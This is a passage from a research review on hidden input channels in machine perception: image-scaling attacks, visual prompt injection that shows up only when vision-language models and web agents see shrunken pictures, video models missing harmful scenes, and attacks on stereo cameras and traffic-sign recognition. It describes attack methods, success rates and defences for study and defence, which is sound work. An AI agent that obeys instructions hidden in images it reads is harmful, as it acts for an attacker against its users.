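Quiring and colleagues recommend scaling methods that use every pixel, particularly area scaling. When they designed new attacks against area scaling, the network still gave the attacker's answer every time, but the hidden picture was always visible in the full-size image. Area scaling is slower and loses a little detail, since a plain average can blur structures that a network needs.

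They also built a filter for systems that have to keep a vulnerable scaling method. It finds the pixels that the scaling software will use and replaces each with the median of the surrounding pixels. The filter restored the original label for at least 99.6% of attacked pictures and left the label unchanged for about 99% of normal ones. Filtering a picture took roughly a tenth as long as classifying it with VGG19. Attacks designed to defeat the filter left traces that people noticed in the vast majority of cases.

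Other researchers try to detect altered pictures. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) presents detectors for attacks that replace the whole picture and for attacks that change only part of it. Quiring and colleagues consider detection not enough on its own, because the system still has to handle the pictures it rejects.

Trail of Bits doubts that choosing the least vulnerable scaling method is a sound defence, since attacks are not limited to the common methods. It recommends that services stop shrinking pictures and limit the size of uploads instead. If a service has to shrink them, it should show users the version that the model receives, even in command-line tools. Trail of Bits considers the strongest defence to be requiring the user's explicit confirmation before text in a picture can start a sensitive action. Black Hat Europe's *Weaponizing Image Scaling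 Against Production AI Systems* (2025), the summary of a conference talk on the same work, extends the concern to audio conversion and other processing steps.

A newer attack supports these doubts. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, tested 300 pictures with instructions hidden in detailed scenes, such as foliage and woven fabric. They gave each picture to four commercial models at 512 by 512 pixels and again after shrinking it. An attack counted as successful if the model reported the instruction in the small version but not in the large one.

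| Width and height after shrinking | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 64 pixels | 58.75% |
| 128 pixels | 17.68% |
| 224 pixels | 6.85% |
| 336 pixels | 5.60% |

The attack is therefore a serious problem only for systems that shrink pictures drastically. Zhao and colleagues call the 64-pixel setting a stress test and do not assume that commercial models use it.

They also placed the pictures on web pages and had two AI agents, which can click and type, work on those pages. One agent noticed the hidden instruction in about 68% of cases and the other in 30%, but they took a relevant harmful action in 4.0% and 3.7% of cases, respectively. In the baseline condition, the rates were 2.3% and 1.7%. If each figure covers all 300 pictures, the agents took 12 and 11 harmful actions, compared with 7 and 5 in the baseline, and these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

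In a separate test with 100 pictures, the attack's success rate was 68% without filters and between 67% and 69% with area scaling, JPEG compression and three other common filters. The filters probably made little difference because this attack does not rely on skipped pixels. The instruction is a coarse pattern obscured by fine detail, and averaging removes the detail. This is not aliasing in the strict sense, because filtering before sampling does not remove the pattern.

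The researchers' own defence, ScaleGuard, compares the large picture with nine smaller versions and rejects it if text consistently appears only in the small ones. This cut the attack success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. When the attacker adapted to the defence, ScaleGuard cut the rate from 42.5% to 15.0%. It rejected none of 70 harmless pictures, but with such a small sample, the true rate of false alarms could still be about 4%. ScaleGuard must process ten versions of every picture, and Zhao and colleagues do not report how long that takes.

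They do not claim that people cannot see the instructions, and they did not test this. Someone who steps back from the screen might be able to read the instructions, because distance hides fine detail much as shrinking the image does.

### Skipped positions inside a network

Sampling continues inside many neural networks. A convolutional network, for many years the standard type for image recognition, applies small pattern detectors across the picture and maps how strongly each detector responds at each position. At several stages, it keeps only some of the positions, for instance every second one, to save computation.

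In principle, when an object moves sideways in an image, a convolutional network's responses should move with it and the final answer should stay the same. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) explains why the answer often changes. For example, a detector might respond only when an eye is exactly in the centre of its view. If the network keeps only the responses at even-numbered pixels, it registers an eye centred on one of those pixels but misses the same eye one pixel further on.

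The sampling theorem gives the condition for avoiding this. Let r(x) be the detector's response at position x, and let x_i be the positions that the network keeps. If r contains no frequencies above the Nyquist frequency of those positions, the skipped responses follow from the kept ones:

r(x) = Σ_i B(x − x_i) × r(x_i)

Here B is a fixed function that fills the gaps. Adding up both sides over all positions x gives

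Σ_x r(x) = K × Σ_i r(x_i)

where K is the sum of B over all positions and does not depend on i. The left side stays the same when the object moves, as long as the object does not leave the picture, so the sum over the kept positions stays the same too. Many networks base their answer on such sums or averages. A detector that responds over a broad area can meet the condition, but a sharply tuned one cannot.

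Azulay and Weiss tested six trained networks on 1,000 photographs each. In one test, they cut a square from each photograph, then moved the cut by one pixel. For the five networks with published figures, the most likely label changed in 5% to 14% of cases. In another test, they placed a small copy of the photograph on a black background and moved it by one pixel. The label then changed in 11% to 29% of cases. The often-quoted figure of 30% comes from unusual pictures like these, of a kind not used to train the networks. The lower range is a better guide to ordinary photographs, though it is still high for a change that Azulay and Weiss judged imperceptible after looking at the pairs themselves.

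Classifiers trained on the output of a network's early layers changed their answer less than 5% of the time when the picture shifted by one pixel, but those trained on later layers were less stable. In InceptionResNetV2, the combined subsampling factor is 60 in each direction, so only one shift in 3,600 is guaranteed to leave the answer unchanged. Zhang (2019) confirmed the prediction that networks give the same answer when the picture moves by an exact multiple of their subsampling factor.

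These shifts meet all three conditions for a hidden input channel, although they can occur without an attacker and nobody controls the outcome. On the road, a distant sign moves slightly in the image from frame to frame, so the network itself may cause some of the unsteady detections that researchers attribute to lighting or the camera.

The textbook remedy is to blur each map of responses before skipping positions, which is an anti-aliasing filter inside the network. Azulay and Weiss found that this only partly works. Blurring would be enough in a purely linear network, but networks also apply nonlinear steps between the filters, such as setting negative values to zero, and these create new high frequencies. Training on more shifted and resized pictures also helped only partly, because the networks learned to ignore shifts mainly in pictures that resembled the training set. *Truly shift-invariant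 convolutional neural networks* (2020) proposes a network design intended to remove the dependence on position altogether. This design would not necessarily help with small changes in size, and Azulay and Weiss found that enlarging an object from 100 to 101 pixels could also change the answer.

### Video models that skip most frames

AI models that summarise videos often process very few of the frames, because each frame adds computation. *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that many models take 8, 16 or 32 frames at regular intervals, regardless of the video's length. Sixteen frames from a two-minute video are eight seconds apart, so a four-second scene can fall entirely between two of them. With 32 frames from an hour-long video, the gaps are nearly two minutes long.

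Here the person perceives more than the model receives, the reverse of a hidden input channel. This matters when people rely on the model's summary instead of watching the video. For example, a moderator who reads that a video shows a cookery lesson may never see the violent scene in the middle.

To measure the effect, Cao and colleagues replaced four seconds of ordinary videos with scenes of violence, crime or pornography at random points. They asked five openly available models whether the videos contained such material. Each model wrongly answered "no" for between 93% and 100% of the videos. One model that selects frames by their content instead of at regular intervals still missed 98%.

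Gaps between frames cannot explain all of these failures. If the frames are eight seconds apart, a four-second scene inserted at a random point will include one of them half the time. The models must therefore have received a frame of the inserted scene in many of the videos and still answered "no". They also missed harmful videos that were present in every frame. They missed a half-transparent video laid over the frames in 76% to 100% of cases, and a small one in the corner in 71% to 99%.

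Cao and colleagues blame two further weaknesses. The models compress each frame heavily, which removes small details, and they give too little weight to the remaining details when writing their answers. To check the second weakness, the researchers tested the image-processing part of one model separately and found that it recognised harmful videos much more often than the complete model did. The 93% to 100% figure therefore reflects all three weaknesses together, and the share due to skipped frames alone is unknown.

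Even correct answers could be unreliable. When a model reported a crime, the researchers asked when it happened, and in one case the model placed a theft at 59 minutes in a video less than two minutes long.

The researchers chose settings they considered clearly visible to viewers, but they report no test with people. They tested only open models small enough to run on two consumer graphics cards, so the results may not apply to the strongest current systems. As remedies, they suggest choosing frames relevant to the user's question, checking some frames separately with a model for still images, and giving visual information more weight. Checking random frames would still miss some, but an uploader could not predict which.

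### Stripes that shift an obstacle

Software can also go wrong when it compares two pictures. A stereo camera takes two pictures from slightly different positions, and software looks for the same point in both. The closer an object is, the further apart its two images are. If f is the focal length in pixels, b the distance between the two lenses and d the shift in pixels, the object's distance is

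Z = f × b / d

The calculation depends on finding the right match, which is difficult when a pattern repeats. *DepthVanish* (2025) explains that if a pattern repeats every s pixels, shifts of d, d + s, d − s and so on all match about equally well. Suppose a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and lenses 12 centimetres apart faces railings 12 metres away. The correct shift is 10 pixels. If the railings repeat every 4 pixels, a shift of 6 fits just as well but puts them at 20 metres, and a shift of 14 puts them at 8.6 metres.

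The ambiguity resembles aliasing, but more pixels would not remove it, because a perfectly regular pattern matches itself at any resolution.

*Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, September 2026) showed that simple repeating patterns can control the distance that stereo systems report. It traces the weakness to the cameras' pixel sampling and calibration. With the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, the largest errors made an obstacle seem 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. The researchers also tested a second commercial camera, two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks for estimating depth, and a system that combines stereo with lidar. They found the same basic weakness across the sensors, algorithms and AI models tested, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*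 (2026).

In a driving test, a checkerboard-like pattern projected onto the back of a car made the system behind it judge part of the car to be closer than it was. Half a second of projection was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used autonomous driving framework. In simulation, the attack worked at up to 40 km/h, a speed at which a car covers 12 metres in about a second. Overestimating the distance may be more dangerous, because a car that places an obstacle 20 metres too far away might brake too late. The paper's abstract gives a driving result only for false braking.

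An earlier result suggests that repetition alone is not always enough. In *DepthVanish*, a patch with a simple repeated pattern hardly affected the estimate, which was 7.1 metres for a true distance of 7, possibly because the edges of a patch match at only one distance and so help the software find the right answer. According to the University of Florida's account, however, a small pattern can be enough if it is in the right place.

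People at the scene would see the stripes or checks but have no reason to connect them with how a car estimates distance. Neither the abstract nor the university's account mentions a test with observers. A projected pattern, unlike a printed or painted one, would fade in daylight.

Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, says such errors "can also happen naturally", without an attacker, for example at a fence with regular bars. Existing defences failed in the team's tests. For standard matching algorithms, the researchers developed software that detects when several matches score almost equally well and prevents the system from choosing a wrong one. They also modified the neural networks to respond differently to repeating patterns, instead of training them on more examples.

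## From laboratory tests to vehicles on the road

Most published success rates for attacks on vehicle cameras measure how many frames the system misreads, but a driver assistance system rarely acts on a single frame. A misread stop sign endangers people only if the error persists through several more stages of software and the driver does not correct it. *On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (2022), a survey of attacks and defences, found that 90.5% of the works it covered measured effects on a single AI component, such as an object detector. Only 16 of 63 measured any effect on how the vehicle drove.

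### From a wrong frame to a wrong manoeuvre

When software fails to detect a sign or misclassifies it, the consequences depend on how far away the sign is. A car travelling at speed v with deceleration a needs a distance of v² / (2a) to stop. At 30 mph (48 km/h), braking hard at 6 metres per second squared, that is 15 metres, plus the distance the car covers while the software responds. If the software misses a stop sign at 40 metres but detects it at 25, the car can still stop in time.

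Tracking software then links detections from successive frames. It typically starts a track after H detections in a row and deletes it after R misses in a row. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) gives H and R as 4 and 6 for Baidu's Apollo, 3 and 5 for the driving platform Autoware, and 4 and 40 for a research system. If an attack has a 90% chance of hiding a tracked object in each frame, independently of other frames, its chance of hiding the object throughout a given run of R frames is 0.9 to the power R, or 53% for R = 6 and 1.5% for R = 40.

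Tracking can also preserve an error. If a tracker keeps an object for 60 frames after losing sight of it, an attack that only hides the object has to work for two seconds at 30 frames per second to be sure of success. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019) describes an attack that misleads the tracker's prediction of where the object will go next. This attack needed wrong detections in only two or three consecutive frames on average.

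Maps and other sensors offer another check. A map can supply a stop sign that the camera missed, and radar or lidar can indicate that a detected obstacle isn't there. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, surveyed 121 papers and found that only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation had been tried against a system that combines several sensors. Combining sensors doesn't help if the software gives most weight to the one that is wrong, as the Tesla's software apparently did when the car braked for a projected pedestrian.

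Next, planning software decides what the car should do. A false obstacle close ahead leads almost directly to braking, but according to Zhang, Luo and colleagues, a misread sign causes harm only in particular situations. For example, if the car in front is already stopping at the junction, the car behind will stop too, even if it doesn't detect the sign. Planning software also has rules that researchers omit when they build their own system from a detector, a tracker and a predictor. Apollo does not predict the movement of objects below a certain speed, so an attack that relies on a false prediction for a parked car would fail against Apollo.

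The driver is the last safeguard. A driver who can see a stop sign still has to notice that the car is not slowing down for it. The Autopilot crashes into emergency vehicles suggest that supervision can fail even when the hazard is in plain view for several seconds.

Some newer driving systems replace many of these stages with one large neural network. *AD²* (2026) tests three camera attacks on such systems in simulated traffic, measuring traffic violations and how much of the route the car completes. Zhang, Luo and colleagues exclude these systems from their survey, so their conclusions about where errors fade may not apply to them.

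### Hiding a stop sign in simulation

Wang and colleagues tested whether hiding a stop sign from a detector makes a car drive past the sign. They filmed printed signs with adversarial patches, which a bystander would see, at distances from 45 metres down to 4. They measured how often four object detectors found the sign at each distance, then fed detections to a simulated car at the same rates.

The attacks hid the stop sign in 5.2% to 71.2% of cases, depending on the attack and detector. None made the simulated car run the sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph. The detectors usually found the sign again at close range, so the car was tracking it before it had to brake.

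The attack also accounts for only about five percentage points of the 71.2% figure. The detector in that test, YOLOv2, missed the unaltered sign 66% of the time, averaged over the same distances, and never found it beyond 20 metres. Between 10 and 15 metres, the detector found the attacked sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks for the distances at which a car can still stop, the car ran the stop sign in about 70% of runs on average, with a range of 10% to 100% depending on the attack and speed. Some of the original attacks were also dangerous under other conditions. At 35 mph, with Apollo's tracking settings, one caused no violations when the car braked hard but caused them in 20% of runs when it braked gently. Gentle braking has to begin about 36 metres from the sign instead of 20, and the attack worked better at that distance.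 A T-shirt pattern designed to hide its wearer led to collisions in about 47% of simulated runs without any redesign.

The same success rate can lead to no violations or to many, depending on where the errors occur and how the car brakes, so these results don't support a general rule that frame-level errors are harmless.

### Four commercial cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) describes the first large test on commercial cars. The researchers tried three published attacks on the sign recognition systems of four cars from top-selling brands. The attacks use stickers with swirling, multicoloured patterns to make the software miss a real sign or report one that is not there. People can see the stickers, so they are not a hidden input channel, but the study shows how finished products handle errors that earlier researchers had measured only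 on academic models.

Two of the 30 combinations tested succeeded (6.67%), compared with an average success rate of 51.6% in the original papers. These rates are only roughly comparable, because papers in this field usually count frames and the new study counted what the car's system finally reported, but the gap is too large for that difference to explain. Both successes involved the same car and were fully reliable, so the failures of the other 28 combinations do not mean that commercial systems are immune.

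The cars drove in mild conditions, at 5 mph (8 km/h) in a rooftop car park, with three runs for each combination. An attack that works on one drive in five would fail in all three runs about half the time.

UC Irvine (2025), where Wang did the research, announced the study in more alarming terms, as proof that stickers "can confuse self-driving vehicles". The cars were consumer models, in which the driver remains responsible, and the announcement omits the overall success rate. It does include Wang's important qualification that hiding a sign was harder than expected, although faking a stop sign was "much easier than we expected".

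### Why a stored sign changes the odds

Wang attributes this contrast to spatial memorisation, which the team found in three of the four cars. Once the system detects a sign, it keeps it in memory until the car passes the sign's position. Ordinary tracking deletes an object after enough missed detections, but with spatial memorisation, later misses have no effect.

Suppose an attack succeeds at each detection opportunity with probability x, and the car has m opportunities before it passes the sign. To hide a real sign, the attack must succeed every time, because a single detection puts the sign in memory. To make a false sign appear, it needs to succeed only once. If the opportunities are independent, the probabilities are

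P(hide) = x^m

P(appear) = 1 − (1 − x)^m

The table gives the results for ten opportunities.

| Success at each opportunity | Sign stays hidden | False sign appears |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost 0% | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 90% | almost 100% |

An attack that hides a sign nine times out of ten would fail on about two drives in three, while one that produces a false sign only one time in ten would succeed on about the same share of drives.

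Neighbouring frames show the same sign from nearly the same angle in the same light, so real opportunities are not independent. If an attack works on some drives and fails completely on others, as GhostStripe's untargeted version tended to, hiding a sign is easier than the formula predicts and faking one is harder.

An opportunity may also span more than one frame. On its best drive, GhostStripe's targeted version produced the wrong sign in 97% of frames. At 30 frames per second, that leaves about seven other frames in the eight seconds the sign was in view. If the software read the sign correctly in those frames, one would be enough for a system that stores a sign after a single detection, but seven scattered frames would not help a system that requires four detections in a row.

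Speed also matters because a slower car gets more opportunities. With x at 90%, a car that has 10 opportunities at 30 mph would miss the sign on 35% of drives. At 5 mph, it would have 60 opportunities and miss the sign on only 0.2% of drives. The car park tests may therefore make hiding a sign look harder, and faking one look easier, than at normal speeds.

The software also has to recognise a fake sign early enough for it to affect the car. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tests in simulation whether a vehicle stops for a fake stop sign. An earlier method produced signs that the software recognised only at close range, too late to influence the vehicle's decision.

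Spatial memorisation cannot fully explain why so few attacks succeeded on the commercial cars. Every attack failed on the one car without it, and both successes were on a car that has it. The attacks may not have suited the commercial software, since patterns designed for one model often fail on another.

### How close the tests come to real driving

The table arranges the main results by what the researchers tested.

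| Level of evidence | Main results | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Single or digitally altered images | flickering lamp on a mug; laser stripes added to recorded video | changing distance and light |
| Video filmed from a vehicle | GhostStripe; PaniCar; infrared laser of Sato and colleagues; patterned infrared light | the vehicle's own driving software |
| System in a parked car | FLASH on OpenPilot | steering and braking |
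| Simulation | stop sign attacks of Wang and colleagues; stereo patterns at up to 40 km/h | real sensors and lighting |
| Commercial car in motion | phantoms; stickers on road signs | normal speeds and traffic |

The order is approximate. A simulation can include the complete chain from detection to braking, which the parked-car test cannot, but its virtual camera may not reproduce the exposure and readout effects that create a hidden channel. The stereo study belongs to two levels because it also included a driving test with a pattern projected onto a car.

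People could see the signal in every result in the last row. The flicker and near-infrared attacks on road signs reached only the second level, where the tests used a real camera on a real vehicle but recognition software that the researchers chose. Second-hand accounts tend to obscure this limitation. For example, SoS-VO's *GhostStripe Attack Haunts Self-Driving Cars by Making Them Ignore Road Signs* warns that the attack could affect drivers of Tesla and Apollo vehicles, but the road tests used Apollo's reference camera without its sign recognition.

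### Two readings of the risk

On one reading, practical constraints keep the risk low. Infrared light and projected patterns fade in daylight, beams have to stay on target while the car moves, and the error has to last until the car is close. Zhang, Luo and colleagues point out that a false or missing object has to be near the car to cause hard braking or a collision, but that laser, infrared and strong-light attacks on cameras lose effect at close range because the object covers more pixels and shows more detail. Attackers also rarely know which sensors and software a car uses. The low success rate in commercial cars fits this view, although those attacks used stickers, which need no aiming and work in daylight.

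On the other reading, the constraints have little bearing on failures that need no attacker. LED message boards have already lost parts of their text on camera, and emergency lights have reduced detectors' confidence in real vehicles, though nobody had to aim these lights. An attacker needs the right light, distance and timing at one chosen place, but with millions of cars on the road, ordinary lamps will sometimes produce a bad combination by chance. Such failures leave little trace, because a driver who saw a normal traffic signal has nothing unusual to report.

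The first reading is more convincing for deliberate attempts to hide a sign, especially from a car that stores signs in memory. It is less convincing for false signs and obstacles, which may need to fool the system only briefly. The second reading is more convincing for accidental failures, but nobody has published how often ordinary lighting causes a car in normal traffic to wrongly brake, steer or ignore a signal.

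### Evidence from public roads

A brief search of web pages and news reports found no confirmed case of someone using a hidden input channel to attack a vehicle on a public road. Such attacks may still have occurred, especially since crash reporting is poorly suited to revealing them.

In the United States, NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires manufacturers to report certain crashes if a driver assistance system that both steers and controls speed was in use within the 30 seconds before impact. The crash must have killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The rules for more highly automated vehicles also cover some crashes that damage only property.

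A car generates no report if it runs a stop sign without hitting anything, or if it brakes for a false obstacle and the driver behind stops in time. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice from May, NHTSA rejected proposals to collect reports of near misses because they would burden companies. The agency also declined to require details such as the timing of traffic signals, though it can request more information when it investigates a crash.

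Even a serious crash may go unreported. NHTSA acknowledges that many driver assistance systems record little about a crash and that a manufacturer may never learn of one unless the owner reports it. Cars with better data connections therefore produce more reports, which makes comparisons between manufacturers unreliable.

NHTSA expects about 3,700 initial reports a year on driver assistance systems. The published data include details such as the road surface, the crash scene and the car's movement before impact, but not camera images. Any mention of unusual lighting would most likely be in the written account of the crash, which companies can ask NHTSA to keep confidential. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* objects to this confidentiality because the accounts help outside researchers work out how a crash happened.

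## How hidden channels are looked for

Crash reports seldom show what a vehicle's camera recorded, so engineers have to look for hidden input channels before a system goes on the road. They can measure the sensor, inspect the model's input, compare how several sensors record the same scene, or use simulation and automated testing to search many conditions.

A harmless example shows what each method can find. At dusk, an LED sign outside a car park shows 8 free spaces. The sign flashes 100 times a second, too fast for people to notice, and is lit for 2 milliseconds of each 10-millisecond cycle. People see a steady 8. Two cameras film the sign at about 30 frames per second. Camera A exposes each frame for 1 millisecond. If its exposures start at random points in the sign's cycle, it catches some light in (2 + 1) / 10, or 30%, of frames and records a blank panel in the rest. Camera B exposes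 each frame for 10 milliseconds, one full cycle, and records the 8 every time.

### Sorting the possible signals

Nobody can try every signal on every sensor, so researchers have looked for ways to organise the search. Yan, Shin and colleagues (2020), in *A Minimalist Approach to Formalizing Analog Sensor Security*, describe a sensor as a chain of components. Each component has a transfer function f_i, the rule that turns its input into its output:

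x_(i+1) = f_i(x_i, n_i)

Here x_i is the signal that enters component i, and n_i is the noise that gets in at that point. The final reading, y, depends on the original signal x_1 and on the noise at every stage, n. An attacker adds interference, a′, at one or more stages:

y = f(x_1, n + a′)

The model divides an attack into steps that get a signal into the chain and steps that reshape it so that later components accept it. With the inaudible voice commands described earlier, ultrasound enters through the microphone, and the squaring in the microphone's response turns it into audible speech. Most known attacks need five or fewer steps, and blocking one can stop the attack. Yan, Shin and colleagues argue that such analysis might have predicted a 2017 attack on accelerometers from earlier work on microphones and gyroscopes. Predicting a known attack in hindsight is a weaker test than finding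 an unknown flaw.

The model is designed to exclude changes to the thing being measured, such as warming a thermometer with a hairdryer. It therefore doesn't cover an image of a pedestrian projected onto a road, which the camera records correctly. It also excludes digital processing, so it doesn't cover pictures that change when software shrinks them.

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities*, sort unintended signals by their physical type. An out-of-range signal is the type the sensor measures but is too strong or at the wrong frequency, like ultrasound reaching a microphone. A cross-field signal is a different type, like a laser beam that makes a microphone record sound. This gives testers a reason to try signals outside the range on a sensor's data sheet, as well as types of signal the sensor isn't meant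 to measure.

In an earlier survey, *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2020) group attacks by how the signal gets in, for instance through electromagnetic waves, wires or sound, and separate defences that prevent an attack from those that detect one. The attacks target the conversion of a physical quantity into an electrical one, a step that Giechaskiel and Rasmussen point out cannot be authenticated. Light, unlike a digital message, cannot carry a signature that proves who sent it. A tester therefore needs something to compare the reading with, such as a second sensor or a known scene.

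In *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, Gupta and Passerone (2026) present the broadest and newest of these frameworks. They adapt a list of 16 points of attack on biometric systems, such as fingerprint readers, to vehicle vision, and arrive at three targets (the data, the model and its inputs) and eight types of attack. GhostStripe, the flickering light on a stop sign, is an attack on inputs. The survey treats lighting and weather as conditions that can strengthen or mask an attack, not as attacks. The car park sign therefore fits none of the eight types, although it changes what the model receives.

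### Measuring the sensor

Engineers characterise a sensor by exposing it to known signals and recording its output. For a camera, they vary the light's flicker frequency, wavelength and intensity. They can then compare the resulting response curves with human thresholds to find the ranges where only the sensor responds.

Testing a camera for flicker requires a light source that is more predictable than the camera. According to Image Engineering, the test lamp must let engineers control its intensity, frequency, phase and the share of time it is on. One of the company's lamps runs on direct current, which keeps its output very stable for cameras with short exposures. Engineers place the lamp outside the camera's view to test how flicker affects a lit surface, and inside the view to test how the camera records the lamp itself.

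The table shows the expected results of such a measurement for the two cameras. The percentages, calculated with the exposure formula given earlier, show how much of a light's variation at its basic frequency reaches the recording.

| Flicker | Person with a steady gaze | Camera A (1 ms) | Camera B (10 ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 Hz | sees flicker | almost 100% | 76% |
| 100 Hz | sees steady light | 98% | 0% |
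| 150 Hz | sees steady light | 96% | 21% |
| 250 Hz | sees steady light | 90% | 13% |

At 100 Hz, the sign's frequency, camera A records nearly all the flicker, while people and camera B detect none. The measurement therefore reveals the channel before anyone films the sign. It also shows that camera B has a hidden channel, because it would record some flicker from a sign pulsing at 150 Hz.

The limits of human perception are less precise than those of sensors, because people may still notice a sign flickering at 100 Hz when they move their eyes. If engineers use the threshold for a steady gaze, they will mark as hidden some signals that a driver might notice. In a safety test, this error is better than missing a hidden channel because it leads only to extra checks.

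Ordinary performance tests cannot replace a search for vulnerabilities. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *PhyFuzz* that these tests measure a sensor's accuracy and sensitivity under the conditions it was designed for, while such a search has to use signals outside those conditions. Yan, Shin and colleagues likewise advise designers to check that real components behave as theory predicts "even for abnormal input".

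Characterisation can't show whether a signal affects the model's output. Camera A might record a faint flicker on a wall, but the flicker may not change what the software does. The curves are also valid only for the settings used in the test, so if camera B shortens its exposure in bright light, its column in the table no longer applies.

### Inspecting the model's input

Engineers can feed known pictures through the whole system and save each image exactly as it reaches the model. They can then compare it with the original to see whether the software has cropped, shrunk or otherwise altered it.

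A test chart with stripes of different widths makes it easy to see when software shrinks images carelessly. When a picture is shrunk to a quarter of its width, stripes that repeat every five pixels turn into broad false stripes. Nearest-neighbour scaling shows the false stripes at full contrast, while area scaling reduces their contrast to about a quarter of that. A smoother filter would leave an almost even grey. A sharp edge on the chart shows how much the system blurs or sharpens the image, and a row of grey patches shows how it changes brightness.

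In the car park, this inspection can find a fault that the camera measurements missed. Suppose the 8 is 22 pixels tall in camera B's picture, with strokes two pixels thick, and its middle bar covers rows 10 and 11, counting from zero at the top. If the software keeps only every fourth row, starting with row 0, it keeps rows 8 and 12 but drops the middle bar between them. It also keeps row 0 of the top bar and row 20 of the bottom bar. If the vertical strokes survive too, the model receives a 0 and treats the car park as full. Camera B recorded the sign correctly, so a reviewer who watches its full-size video sees an 8.

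Reviewers should therefore see the model's actual input, as Trail of Bits also recommended for services that shrink uploaded pictures. In most frames from camera A, they would see a blank panel and might assume the sign was off unless someone had noted that it was on.

Charts also have limits, because a camera may treat a flat printed chart differently from a bright sign at dusk. Some camera processors adjust noise removal, contrast and exposure to the scene. The saved input does not show what happens inside the model either, where a network may skip positions again.

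### Comparing sensors on one scene

In differential testing, engineers record the same scene with sensors that differ in one respect, such as shutter, exposure, filter or frame rate, and compare the recordings. Kühr and colleagues, for example, compared the same camera with and without an infrared cut filter.

In about 70% of frames from the car park, camera A records a blank panel and camera B records an 8. A tester can detect the problem from this mismatch without knowing anything about the sign's electronics. To tell which camera is right, the tester also needs a person at the scene or a separate light sensor to confirm that the sign was on.

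A second camera of the same kind is a poor check on the first, especially if the system synchronises them. If both cameras have 1-millisecond exposures that start at the same moment, they always give the same result, and both miss the sign in 70% of frames. If the exposures start independently, exactly one camera captures the lit sign in 42% of frames (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), and both miss it in 49%.

Pictures from different cameras can also differ for harmless reasons, such as different views of the sign or a slight delay between shots of a moving car. Comparing the software's readings of the pictures instead of their pixels avoids many false alarms, but it misses differences that don't yet change the reading.

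Some of the defences that Yan, Shin and colleagues describe apply the same principle while a system is running. One adds a receiver for signals that the main sensor should ignore, such as a microphone to detect sound that could disturb a motion sensor. Others combine readings from several sensors, wavelengths or moments.

Whether a vehicle can make such comparisons depends on how it combines its sensors' data. Gupta and Passerone explain that some systems merge the data before producing a result for each sensor, so an error in one sensor can spread into the combined picture of the road. If the software processes each sensor's data separately first, it can compare the results, but it may lose some of the benefit of analysing the data together. Companies also use different sensors. By Gupta and Passerone's count, Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, 4 lidar units and 6 radar units,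 while Tesla's recent cars have 8 to 11 exterior cameras and no lidar.

Using more kinds of sensor does not guarantee that their readings will disagree when one is wrong. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues conclude that combining sensors cannot completely protect a system from unintended signals. *The Next Frontier in AV Security* (2026), a review of 48 studies, describes a shift from attacks on single sensors to attacks on the combination of sensors. Only a camera can read the number on the car park sign, so radar and lidar could not reveal camera A's mistake.

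### Simulation

Simulation lets engineers test combinations of camera and light properties that would take too long to test in a laboratory. According to Wittpahl and colleagues, ten properties determine how a light's flicker appears in a recording. Five belong to the camera: exposure time, sensitivity, the amount of charge a pixel can hold, readout timing and the HDR method. Five belong to the light: frequency, the share of time it is on, intensity, waveform and spectrum. Ten values for each property would give 10 billion combinations, which would take more than 300 years to test at one second each.

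A simulation uses a description of the light and the camera to calculate the pixel values the camera would record. For the car park sign, it could repeat the calculation for many exposure times. The sign would appear in 30% of frames at 1 millisecond, 60% at 4 milliseconds and all frames at 8 milliseconds or longer. Camera B therefore records the sign in every frame only if its exposure is at least 8 milliseconds. In sunlight, the camera might shorten its exposure and start to miss the sign, which a recording made at dusk would not reveal.

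A simulation's results are only as accurate as its model of the camera. A simulation that fixes the exposure at 10 milliseconds will miss camera B's daytime problem. The abstract of Wittpahl and colleagues' paper names the HDR method and the light's spectrum as causes of flicker, but does not list them among the features its simulation includes. Real cameras also have lens flare, noise and unpublished processing. Such differences can matter a lot. Guo and colleagues' neural network for detecting GhostStripe, for example, did much worse on real stripes than on simulated ones.

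Simulators for testing driving often focus on things other than hidden channels. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a system that turns written descriptions into virtual scenes and flags those in which the vehicle breaks a safety limit. The scenes vary in layout, with obstructed views, clutter and narrow passages. This can reveal dangerous situations that nobody had thought of, but varying the layout alone would not reveal that a sign disappears from camera images at certain exposure times.

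### Automated search with physical signals

Zheng and colleagues built PhyFuzz, a tool that tests real sensors instead of simulated ones. It adapts fuzzing, a common way of finding software faults by feeding a program many unusual inputs. PhyFuzz directs sound, laser light or radio waves at a sensor and checks whether the readings change. It works without information about the sensor's inner workings.

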